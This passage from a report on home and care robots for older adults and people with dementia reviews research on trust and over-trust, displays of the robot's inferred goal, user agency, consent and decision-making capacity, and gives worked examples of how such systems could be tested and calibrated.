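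The questions included "Would you like to use a home-care robot when receiving care yourself?" People under 65 were the most open to the idea, more so than the older people who are likely to need care soonest. Women were slightly more positive than men. People who followed news about robots or wanted to test new ones were also more willing.

About 80 per cent of users would share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 per cent would share it with robotics companies. These figures reflect trust in an organisation, which can be high or low regardless of how often the robot makes mistakes. University College Dublin also cites an earlier study in which more than 70 per cent of the Irish public would let robots provide home care for older adults. Agreeing that robots may care for older people in general is easier than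 accepting pills from one.

### Experience with a real robot

In *Exploring Older Adults' Perceptions of Trust in Human-Robot Interactions*, Falcon, Hu and Rogers (2026) had 12 people aged 62 to 81 watch and interact with a Stretch robot while it did two household tasks. The participants filled in three standard trust questionnaires before and after, and discussed them in interviews. Later they watched the robot fail at a task and talked about how the error affected their trust.

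Participants in the twelve interviews thought that words such as "sincere" and "moral", which some questionnaires apply to robots, had little to do with their trust. They preferred questions about whether the robot was reliable, consistent and predictable. They disagreed about how much an error would damage their trust, but said its consequences and frequency mattered. Someone might forgive a robot that drops a spoon every week but not one that brings the wrong tablets once a year. Falcon and colleagues recommend asking about specific uses, so "Would you trust this robot to bring your tablets?" is a better question than "Do you trust this robot?" Twelve interviews can show what a questionnaire leaves out, but not how common each opinion is among older people.

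In *Older Adults' Perceptions of Robots with Differing Intelligence in Social Multi-Robot Interactions*, Giorgi, Rajapakse and colleagues (2025) had older adults play a mental game with two similar-looking robots at once. One robot answered accurately and corrected the other, which kept making mistakes. Participants trusted the accurate robot more, but many preferred whichever robot looked nicer to them or seemed fallible in a human way. Liking a robot is therefore different from trusting it, and a questionnaire that doesn't separate the two could give a high score to a likeable robot that is often wrong.

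After the game, the participants were also more willing to use robots for sensitive health matters. Giorgi and colleagues see this as a way to build acceptance. It could also cause over-trust, since success in a game is poor evidence that a robot can handle medicines.

Early experience with the right task can also mislead people. If a robot brings tablets once a day and brings the right ones 96 times in 100, there is a 44 per cent chance (0.96²⁰) that the user will see no mistakes in the first 20 days, and she could then reasonably conclude that the robot never makes any.

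Occasional mistakes may not correct this impression. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which found that a failure lowers trust about 1.5 times as much as a success raises it. If these changes added up, trust would grow over time in any robot that was right more than 60 per cent of the time, because at 60 per cent the gains and losses cancel out (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5). A robot that brought the wrong tablets one day in four would still gain trust. Trust is unlikely to follow such simple arithmetic, particularly if a mistake makes the user ill.

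*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes structured first sessions in which users experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. Showing people when the robot may fail reduces over-trust, and showing them what it can do reduces under-trust. A relative could put an empty tablet box beside the tea tin and let the woman watch the robot mistake one for the other. But she may forget the demonstration by the next day, so her carers need to see it too.

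### What people do after a robot makes a mistake

People may notice that a robot is faulty and still do what it asks. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) had participants interact with a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests. The faults lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability and trustworthiness but did not seem to have much effect on whether they complied. Across both conditions, 27 of the 40 participants poured orange juice on a plant when the robot asked.

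People's willingness to comply also depended on whether the effects of a request could be undone. This offers some hope that they would be more cautious when asked to take tablets, although some people did pour orange juice into a plant's soil when asked, which is also irreversible.

The best-known experiment on over-trust used a staged fire. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how Paul Robinette and his colleagues asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

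The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had come in through. All the volunteers followed its directions, however badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

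The researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Only some of these would apply at home, but politeness could well affect someone who depends on her helpers.

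Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) report in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* that in their earlier computer simulations of an evacuation, unlike in the staged fire, a single mistake could cause a large loss of trust. In other studies, people also followed robots less readily than in the staged fire. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) refers to simulations in which people often followed the crowd instead of the robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) cites a 2015 test by another group in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow it. He argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will predict behaviour in a real emergency. A staged fire also doesn't predict how an older person will treat a familiar robot in everyday life.

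People may also trust a robot more when they are with others. Robohub's *In automation we trust* reports an experiment in which Serena Booth's robot asked people outside a university residence to let it in. People on their own did so in 19 per cent of trials, and groups in 71 per cent. A visiting relative may therefore not guard against over-trust unless someone has explained to them what the robot gets wrong.

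In the staged fire, the robot's errors changed people's behaviour only when they happened during the emergency. This is the most useful detail for dementia care, because people with dementia may not remember yesterday's mistake and so can't use the robot's record to decide whether to trust it today. They need to see what the robot is about to do while they can still stop it.

### Showing the inferred goal

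In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) tested four ways to tell users which goal a robot had inferred. The robot was an arm under shared control that used the same camera-based software as their 2025 study. In two versions, a tablet showed the scene with a box round the object inferred to be the user's goal, or round every candidate with a confidence score. In the two spoken versions, users heard through headphones either the name of the new object whenever the inferred goal changed, or every goal above 40 per cent confidence with its score.

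Twenty-five people, with an average age of 28, tried all four. They also used the robot's help without any feedback and steered with the joysticks alone. In the shelving task, they put sports drinks on the top shelf and mustard bottles on the bottom one. In the sorting task, they picked three of six objects from a cluttered table and dropped them in the right recycling bins in a set order.

All four kinds of feedback increased agreement, the share of the time when the robot's inferred goal matched the user's actual one. They also reduced corrections, counted as the number of times the inferred goal changed during a trial. The inference software was identical throughout, so the improvement came from how people steered once they could see or hear what the robot had inferred. The four versions did not differ significantly on either measure, so revealing all the probabilities was no better for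 coordination than revealing only the inferred goal.

The effect on trust was weaker. In the sorting task, showing only the inferred goal on the screen raised the average trust rating from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. The other three versions made no significant difference there, and none of the four did in the shelving task. People did report more trust and better understanding with the screen than with speech. Their favourite version depended on the task:

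| Version | Preferred for shelving | Preferred for sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Joysticks only | 4% | 8% |
| Robot's help, no feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Speech, inferred goal only | 12% | 16% |
| Speech, likely goals with confidence | 0% | 8% |
| Screen, inferred goal only | 24% | 48% |
| Screen, all goals with confidence | 52% | 16% |

Belsare and colleagues suggest that participants found the extra information interesting when there was little on the table and overwhelming when there was a lot. One participant, distracted by the longer spoken version, said, "I couldn't concentrate on the task at all".

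The confidence scores could also mislead people. In the 2025 version of the software, the score did not depend on how often the robot had been right, so a score of 60 percent does not necessarily mean that the robot is right six times in ten. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* warns that displays of uncertainty need calibrating too, because how a system presents its confidence changes how people use it.

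The study measured how much people trusted the robot, but not whether they trusted it less when it was wrong, so it can't show that feedback calibrates trust. The participants were also young people from a university campus. An older user with a tremor may see that the robot has inferred the wrong goal but be unable to steer clearly enough to correct it.

### Legible motion

A robot can also reveal the inferred goal by how it moves. If the tea and the tablets stand close together on a table, the shortest paths to them look almost the same, so the user cannot tell which one the robot has chosen until the gripper has nearly arrived. A robot with *legible motion* that is reaching for the tea swings a little to the tea's side early on. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa described the idea mathematically in 2013 for robots with tasks of their own.

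Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted it to show what the robot thinks the user wants. At each moment the software picks the movement with the highest score:

score = λ × legibility − distance to the inferred goal after the movement

legibility = log[P(movement | inferred goal) ÷ highest P(movement | any other goal)]

The probabilities come from a noisily rational user model, which estimates how likely the user would be to make the same movement herself. If a movement straight ahead has a probability of 0.45 whether she wants tea or tablets, its legibility is log(0.45/0.45), or 0. If a slight swing to the left has a probability of 0.45 for tea and 0.10 for tablets, its legibility is log(0.45/0.10), or about 1.5. The weight λ sets how far the robot will depart from the shortest path to make its choice clear, and at λ = 0 legibility has no effect on its path.

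Twenty people tested a robot in a computer simulation with two objects close together. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused so they could say whether they thought the robot had understood them and which goal they thought it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility | Felt that the robot had understood | Named the inferred goal correctly | Rating for collaboration (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
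| None (λ = 0) | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
| Medium (λ = 5) | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| High (λ = 10) | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

With ordinary motion, people did little better than guessing between the two objects. The high setting barely improved understanding any further, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, they rated the robot as more intuitive, at an average of 8.3 out of 10 instead of 5.1, and used 27 per cent less effort on the controls. Each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer took the shortest path.

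Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot infers the wrong goal with high confidence. They acknowledge that legible motion would make the mistake easier to see but could also make the robot harder to ignore, because it moves so assertively. Their robot takes over completely when the user releases the joystick, on the assumption that she has seen that its goal is right and is content to let it finish. The software would not distinguish a deliberate release from a hand slipping off the joystick, so the arm would carry on towards whatever goal it had inferred.

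### Displays for poor sight, hearing or memory

Belsare and colleagues leave poor visual conditions and users with motor impairments to future research, so a builder has to choose which display to try first based on the user's abilities.

Someone with poor sight may miss both a box on a screen and a slight swing of the arm. The short spoken version is a better starting point for them, since it improved agreement about as much as the screens did and a few participants liked it best. But if the inferred goal changes often, even single words could interrupt the user repeatedly. The software could wait to speak until the goal has stayed the same for a second, provided that the arm also waits.

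Someone with poor hearing needs a visual signal. The screens in the study showed confidence in colours from red to green, which people with red-green colour blindness would find hard to tell apart. Looking back and forth between a tablet and the arm also takes attention. A light shining on the object would avoid this, as would legible motion if the user can see the arm well. For people with both poor sight and poor hearing, Belsare and colleagues cite earlier work on feedback through touch, though a strong tremor might mask it.

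Poor memory makes a separate screen harder to use, because the person has to remember what the boxes mean. A spoken message is easy to understand but disappears at once. A robot could say "tea" and display a large photograph of the tea tin on its front until it has finished. It should leave out the confidence scores, which did not increase agreement even among young adults.

The woman who has forgotten that she took her noon dose needs to see a reminder, such as "You took these at noon", when she reaches for the box. Showing her the inferred goal would not help. The robot has correctly inferred that she wants tablets, so a picture of them would only reassure her.

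A builder can check whether a display works for a particular user by having the robot sometimes head for the wrong one of two empty cups. Suppose the user stops 4 of 20 wrong attempts without the display and 15 of 20 with it, and lets correct attempts continue equally often with and without it. The display is then helping her catch mistakes, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than a higher questionnaire score.

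## Users' control, consent and decision-making capacity

A user can trust a robot and still want it to do less. She may want to feel that she is moving the arm herself, or to decide what happens in her kitchen even when the robot's choice would be safer. The feeling of causing an outcome oneself is called the *sense of agency*, while making such decisions is part of user autonomy. A user can have either without the other. If she lets a robot feed her so that she has the energy to phone her sister afterwards, she has little sense of agency over the spoon but is living as she chooses. She may also have no say in what she eats, even if she steers every movement of the spoon.

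### How a robot's help affects the sense of agency

According to one psychological theory, people feel less in control when an action's result differs from what they expected. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied this with 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can. Under shared control, the robot's share of the steering, α, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The arm moved only while the participant was using the joystick, even when the robot chose the whole direction. Participants then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw".

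As α rose, the arm took shorter paths, but ratings fell on all four statements. Across 120 grasps, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52, so people tended to feel more in control when the arm took a longer route. Each person contributed five grasps, so the result is less certain than if the grasps had come from 120 different people. In some cases, the participant's rating was still above neutral even though the robot did much of the steering and the path was close to the shortest possible.

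In those exceptions, the person and the robot may have been steering in the same direction. Collier and colleagues propose that software could monitor part of the sense of agency by measuring the angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves. If the user pushes forward and the robot pushes equally hard to the left, the arm moves 18 degrees away from the user's direction at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. If both push forward, the angle is 0 at every value of α. A robot that infers the right goal and takes the route the user would have taken might therefore help a great deal without making the user feel overruled. Average angles were smaller when ratings were higher, but the researchers have not tested a robot that adjusts its help in this way.

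In the second half of the study, participants set α themselves with a dial while they grasped a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 54 per cent of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20 per cent and at 0 in 5 per cent. But the dial started at 0.5, so many people may have left it there. In two thirds of trials they did not turn it during the grasp, perhaps because steering took all their attention. A dial gives users control only if they use it, and someone with a tremor or a poor memory may be less likely to. The starting value is therefore important, and the designer should not choose it alone.

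People do not always choose the setting that performs best. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robotic arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on a level of help. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants chose less efficient settings even after trying the most efficient one.

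### What users with disabilities prefer

More than half of the participants in the joystick study were aged 18 to 24. Collier and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently. The studies of disabled users are older and have few participants.

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues gave ten people with spinal cord injuries weekly sessions with a robot arm for three weeks (*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*). One group controlled every movement and turn of the gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera picture, and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode needed fewer commands and, in this first account, was also faster. The later journal article, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports that the manual group improved markedly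 with practice and that completion times were comparable by the end.

Saving effort did not make people more satisfied. On a scale from −3 to +3, the manual group's average rating of the arm's effect on their lives was 2.19, and the automatic group's was 2.00. The difference is small compared with the variation within the automatic group, and each person used only one mode, so the scores do not show that users prefer manual control. In interviews, users said they could benefit from the automation but liked being in charge in the manual mode.

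Needing more clicks was also strongly linked to lower satisfaction in the automatic group (a correlation of −0.9), but only weakly in the manual group (−0.3). Users may tolerate their own poor performance more readily than a machine's, although groups this small can produce a strong correlation by chance.

Everyone in the automatic group gave up control of the arm's movement but still chose which object it should fetch. A robot that infers the user's goal takes over some of that choice too, and the study did not test how users would feel about this.

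In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues asked people with mobility impairments about feeding robots with different levels of automation. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants tended to prefer modes that took more effort but gave them more control.

These preferences resemble those of non-disabled participants, but the alternatives are different. Most of the people in Kim's study could not pick up any of the test objects without help, so their alternative to the robot was help from another person. Both groups rated the arm very positively. Someone who eats every meal with a robot may also want more automation when tired in the evening than a student wants in a one-hour experiment. Nobody has yet compared disabled and non-disabled people on the same tasks in large enough numbers to measure such differences. The study by Gopinath, Jain and Argall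 included only four disabled and thirteen non-disabled people.

### Confirmation before movement, and help without a request

The control older adults want depends on the task. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about daily difficulties, then showed them videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. Participants often wanted the system to ask before closing a drawer or moving the cart. One wanted to set the speed of the drawers to avoid being startled, and another wanted the cart to announce where it was going.

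Yet all four wanted the cart to come by itself when their hands were full. Two liked the idea of a medicine drawer that opens with a spoken reminder when a dose is due. One would welcome the cart as a seat, but only after asking for it. The participants only watched videos of the machines, so the interviews suggest which settings a builder should offer, but not which ones people would keep after a month.

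People may also expect more inference than they say they want. In *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture*, Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how people use a wall that changes shape. They conclude that users want to feel in control of a room but expect it to infer things they never state. Their design workshops involved architects and designers aged 24 to 34, so older people may have different expectations.

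A robot has to observe a person before it can help her without being asked. In *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden*, Laura Pemberton and two colleagues (2026) had 13 people aged 60 to 70 try assistants in a simulated smart home with motion sensors, a bed sensor and a pill dispenser. In one scene, the assistant spoke to the user in the bathroom because she might be dehydrated. In another, it brought up how often she went to the toilet, which required recording every visit.

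Participants often saw the humanoid version of the assistant as a warden. One said he would accept only so much watching, and another wanted a lot of control over how often the assistant spoke first. Participants found it easier to accept a robotic cat following them around, because real pets do that. But all the versions had the same capabilities, so the cat collected as much information as the humanoid.

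A designer can often reduce the surveillance itself by choosing a simpler form of help:

| Help without a request | What the system must detect | A less intrusive version |
|---|---|---|
| Brings a cart when her hands are full | What she is carrying, all over the home | Watch only the front door, where she brings in shopping |
| Reminds her of a missed dose | Whether she has opened the box | A sensor on the box and no camera |
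| Warns of dehydration | Every drink and every visit to the toilet | Offer a drink at fixed times |
| Calls for help after a fall in the bathroom | Her posture | Track the positions of her joints and store no pictures |

Monitoring at fixed times is less accurate than continuous monitoring, and a joint-tracking system still observes a person in the bathroom. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* by Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) cites an earlier study in which medical staff and caregivers disagreed about how to respond when an older person asked a robot to stop filming in the bathroom. Medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted to respect the request, while caregivers regarded the observation as part of their duty, even if it meant some loss of dignity.

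### Whether too much help makes people dependent

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Margret Baltes and her colleagues observed how nursing-home staff responded to residents who were washing, dressing or eating. Staff usually gave immediate help and attention to residents who waited for help and mostly ignored those who managed alone, so residents could get company by doing less. When the researchers trained staff to encourage independent behaviour, residents did more for themselves. Baltes did not regard all dependence as harmful, since accepting help with dressing can save a person's strength for something they enjoy more.

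A robot could create the same pattern. If it fetches the tea tin whenever the woman hesitates but does nothing when she reaches for the tin, it rewards hesitating but not reaching. A robot's attention may be a weaker reward than a nurse's, but the robot is never too busy to help.

No published trial appears to have measured whether a home robot makes people less able to manage without it. Zhong and Schmiedel argue, without measuring the effect, that relying on a robot to turn on the light could gradually erode a resident's autonomy. Some of Pemberton's participants had similar fears about their physical and mental activity. The closest measurements come from rehabilitation, where engineers have found that patients may put less effort into a movement when a machine moves the limb for them. This effect, called *slacking*, occurs within a session, so it does not show that anyone loses a skill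 over months.

A direct test of whether using a robot reduces people's abilities would compare what they can do with it switched off, before and after several months of use. Dementia also reduces abilities over time, so the test would need a similar group without a robot. If the robot's users went from making tea unaided in 16 of 20 attempts to 10, while the comparison group went from 16 to 13, the robot may account for three of the six successes its users lost.

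Until someone runs such a test, a cautious robot would reward the woman's attempts to do things herself. It could steady the tin while she opens it, and wait a little before taking over. But if her hands hurt, waiting may be unkind, and a robot that withholds help to keep her active is making a decision about her life that she may not agree with.

### Whose wishes count

In dementia care, what a person wants now may conflict with their earlier values, their best interests or their carer's instructions to the robot. Suppose a woman with dementia was a strict vegetarian for fifty years and now asks for a ham sandwich, which goes against her earlier values. Her best interests depend on how much weight the decision-maker gives to her present wish, those values, her pleasure and her health. Her daughter, who cares for her, may have told the robot never to serve meat.

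Philosophers disagree about the first two. Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the values a person lived by should still govern decisions about her after dementia has changed her. Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices the person who exists now to an earlier self who can no longer feel the benefit. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, so their present wishes deserve more respect than Dworkin allowed. A robot is badly placed to settle this, because it can observe that the woman is reaching for the ham but not whether she has changed her mind about meat or forgotten her earlier view.

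The first legal question is whether the person can make the decision themselves. *Decision-making capacity* is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. It applies to one decision at one time, so a person may be able to choose their lunch but not judge a change in their medicine, and may be able to make a decision in the morning that they cannot make at night. Neither a diagnosis of dementia nor a setting in the robot's software that labels the person "impaired" is enough to determine whether they have capacity.

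Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate her choice. Others must assume that she has capacity unless there is evidence that she lacks it. Before concluding that she lacks it, they must take all practicable steps to help her decide, and they may not reach that conclusion merely because her decision is unwise.

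This last rule conflicts with goal inference that treats a poor choice as a mistake. Under the Act, a woman with capacity is entitled to refuse tablets that make her dizzy, even if the robot has inferred that she wants them. The software's designer should therefore not use poor choices as evidence of incapacity, and the robot should treat a clear refusal as a decision until a person has established otherwise.

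If she lacks capacity, anyone who decides for her must act in her best interests. As well as her safety, the decision-maker has to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, consult those who care for her where practicable, and look for a less restrictive option. A relative's instruction has legal authority only in certain cases, such as when the woman has given her daughter a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Otherwise it is useful evidence of what the woman would want.

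Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives more weight to the person's own wishes. States must recognise that disabled people have *legal capacity*, the standing to hold rights and make legally valid decisions, on an equal basis with others. States must also give them access to support in using that capacity, which is called *supported decision-making*. A robot could help by explaining the options in short sentences, showing pictures, or calling a trusted friend. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention stated that, if others cannot determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, they should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences rather than on the person's best interests. Several governments and many lawyers reject the committee's view that Article 12 rules out all decisions made on someone's behalf.

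Carers have their own wishes, which are often reasonable. A husband who has barely slept for a week may want the robot to keep his wife in bed. His exhaustion is a good reason to find him help at night, but it does not change what she wants. The designer should make the robot record whose wish each instruction expresses, so that it never presents the husband's request as hers.

### A resident at the door at night

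In a hypothetical case, an 84-year-old retired baker with dementia walks towards the front door of his care home in his slippers at three o'clock on a winter morning. A robot in the corridor can speak, switch on a light, call the night nurse or lock the door. The man may believe he is late for work, or he may be looking for the toilet, wanting some air or trying to escape a noise that frightened him.

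| Standard | How it applies to him | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, including the right to decide unwisely | He understands that it is night and freezing, and wants some air | Mention the cold, offer his coat and let him go |
| Present wish | He wants to go out | Ask where he is going and help him get there |
| Supported decision-making | He may choose differently once he has the facts | Tell him the time and the weather, give him time to answer, and fetch someone he trusts |
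| Earlier values | He used to take a walk before dawn and hated locked doors | Call the nurse to walk with him |
| Best interests | He lacks capacity for this decision, and the cold could injure him | Call the nurse and use the least restrictive way to keep him safe |
| Caregiver's instruction | His son has said never to let him out | Alert the nurse, but do not treat the instruction as permission to lock the door |

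Under every standard, the robot can begin by switching on the light and calmly asking where he is going. If he wanted the toilet, that may be enough. If he keeps walking, the standards differ on what the robot should do next, and it needs help from a person because it cannot assess his capacity from the way he walks.

One reason to intervene is his false belief. If the bakery closed twenty years ago, going outside will not get him what he wants, and he might turn back if he remembered. He could also fall on the ice or get lost, and the harm could be permanent. Caregivers in the nursing home that Zhong and Schmiedel studied took this view of a milder case, in which a resident wants to walk back from therapy alone. One said that some residents cannot judge the danger, and that safety then comes first.

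One reason for holding back is that the robot may have mistaken a sensible errand for confusion. Blocking a doorway in the dark could also frighten the man into a fall. Locking the door restricts his liberty, which counts as restraint under the Mental Capacity Act whether or not he resists. A carer may restrain him only if she reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to him, and if the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A robot's estimate that he is confused cannot replace her judgement. If the home confines him every night, it needs separate legal authority to deprive him of his liberty.

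When a man in care tries to go out alone, calling the nurse is usually better than letting him go or locking the door, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose he has a 2 per cent chance of serious harm if he goes out alone, and serious harm has a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty of letting him go is then 20. Calling the nurse has a penalty of 5 and cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, for a total of 6. Locking the door removes the risk of going out but has a penalty of 30 for fear and lost freedom.

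| Action | Penalty for the action | Expected penalty for harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 | 20 |
| Call the nurse | 5 | 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 | 6 |
| Lock the door | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the door leads to an enclosed garden on a mild night, the risk might be only 0.2 per cent. Doing nothing would then have a total of 2, and even the call would be unnecessary. If nobody can come and the risk rises to 10 per cent, doing nothing has a total of 100 and the lock seems justified. But the result depends heavily on the penalty for lost freedom. If a designer set it at 10 instead of 30, the robot would lock the door at a risk of 2 per cent whenever the nurse was busy. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a locked door could kill him in a fire, and a low total would not make the lock lawful. A home that needs the lock because nobody can answer a call at night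 has too few staff, and better goal inference would not change that.

Telling him that the bakery is closed today might get him to turn back without force, but it is a half-truth meant to manage him, and a robot could repeat it every night. Asking about his work or offering him tea would often be as effective without misleading him. Staff could also ask him during the day, when he thinks more clearly, what he would like them to do if he heads for the door at night, and record his answer for the nurse and the robot.

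### Consent that continues

Such a conversation is part of consent, which a person with dementia cannot give once and for all. *Placing a Robot* (Ramirez-Nethersole, 2026) describes how a team sought consent before testing Temi, a mobile robot with a screen, in a nursing home near Barcelona. Care workers explained the project to residents in a group session and answered questions. Residents and their families received a plain-language statement to sign. The home chose areas for the test where residents were in better health, and the thirty women who took part could decide whether to use the robot.

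This is careful practice, but the robot stood in the dining hall, where residents ate and spent their free time with friends. A woman could refuse to talk to it, but she could avoid it only by leaving the room. Consent in a shared space therefore has to cover the robot's presence and sensors as well as conversations with it. The same applies at home to husbands, visitors and care workers who share the space.

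A person can agree to a reminder service and then find that an update has added a camera. Her carers should ask for her consent again after any such change, when her condition changes, and at regular intervals. A signature from her family does not replace her own agreement if she can still give it. The robot can also ask permission for everyday actions, such as entering her room. In the study by Zhong and Schmiedel, one resident was content for a robot to knock and enter, while another wanted it to wait for permission.

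Someone who has lost the words for "no" may still push a tray away, turn her head, cover the camera or leave the room. Software that expects mistakes can explain such behaviour away. Suppose a woman refuses a spoonful from a feeding robot 5 times in 100. When she refuses, she turns her head 8 times in 10. When she is willing to eat, she still turns it 1 time in 10, for instance because someone has come in. After she turns her head, the probability that she is refusing is:

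0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30

She is probably still willing to eat, so a robot that acted on the most likely explanation would bring the spoon closer. But pushing food at someone who has refused it is much worse than pausing unnecessarily. If the penalties for these two mistakes are 10 and 1, the robot should stop whenever the probability of refusal is above 1 ÷ 11, or about 0.09. It can offer the spoon again later. If she keeps refusing, it should tell a carer, since she may be in pain or unable to swallow.

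Repeating an offer can put pressure on the user. In the same nursing home, when a person declined therapy, everyone except the residents wanted the robot to encourage them before accepting the refusal. A relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide." A therapist said that staff always try at least twice and judge from the person's reaction whether it is worth saying more. A robot may miss that reaction and can keep asking indefinitely, so it should have a fixed limit on the number of attempts, agreed with the user where possible.

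### What ethicists disagree about

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet older people's emotional needs, because care requires someone who actually cares. In their view, a companion robot makes people happier mainly by misleading them about what it is. They also feared that robots would reduce human contact even if they only did housework, since a cleaner may be one of the few people an isolated person talks to.

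Amanda and Noel Sharkey took a more mixed view in 2012. The dangers they listed included deception, the feeling of being handled like an object, and loss of human contact, privacy and liberty. But they also accepted that a robot could give an older person more control, for example by letting her move around without waiting for staff. One of their worries applies directly to the baker. A robot that can warn someone of danger could easily become one that stops her, and designers might extend this to more and more risks.

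Defenders of care robots reply that critics compare the machines with ideal human care. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in 2010 that if only deep, emotionally engaged care were good enough, we would have to reject much of the care people already give. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued that year that robots could expand the freedom of both carers and the people they care for, because a person who needs less help with physical tasks can spend time with her family as a wife or mother and not only as a patient. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper rank autonomy above the other values in the design of robots for older people at home. Zhong and Schmiedel report that focus groups of older adults and carers agreed with this ranking, except where safety was at risk.

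Much of this disagreement depends on what the robot replaces. If it brings water at four in the morning, when no one would otherwise have come, the Sparrows' concern about lost contact hardly applies. If a care provider uses it to replace the afternoon visit, the concern is serious, even if the robot infers every goal correctly. A family or a regulator can check whether the robot has replaced human contact by counting visits and hours of conversation before and after it arrives.

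The robot also changes the carers' work. Voinea and Wangmo (2025), in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*, argue that caring for someone can be a source of skill, empathy and purpose, and that robots should support this as well as reduce carers' workload. Robots may not reduce the workload, however. In the Barcelona home, Temi's faults took up a good deal of other people's time, often a caregiver's. Within the first seven weeks, it was spending most of its time switched off at the back of the room.

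## How to test such a system and what the rules require

Before anyone depends on a system, its builder needs to know how often it infers the wrong goal. Testing usually starts with recordings and simulations, where mistakes hurt nobody, and ends in people's homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, recommend a similar order. They treat good results in simulation as a reason to start laboratory trials, not as proof that a robot will be reliable.

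| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | How often the inferred goal is right, and whether the probabilities are accurate | How people behave once a robot responds to them |
| Simulated impairments | Which kinds of mistake the software copes with | Whether real users make those mistakes |
| Hidden human operator | Whether people want the help and understand it | How well the software infers goals |
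| Supervised trials with intended users | Faults that only these users reveal | What happens when nobody is there to step in |
| Monitored home use | Breakdowns, workarounds and use over weeks or months | The rate of very rare harm |

### Recordings and simulations

The first test needs recordings of tasks with a known goal, like those used to fit the user model. The designer should put all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the software may score well only because it has learned that person's habits.

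To check calibration, the designer groups the inferences by the system's belief and counts how many in each group were right. Suppose 400 inferences give these results:

| Belief in the inferred goal | Inferences | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 0.58 |
| About 0.90 | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| About 0.99 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |

The average gap between belief and results, weighted by the number of inferences, is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.14, or about 0.12. The last row matters most for safety. A robot that fetches tablets without asking at a belief of 0.99 should be wrong once in 100 times, but this one would be wrong 15 times in 100.

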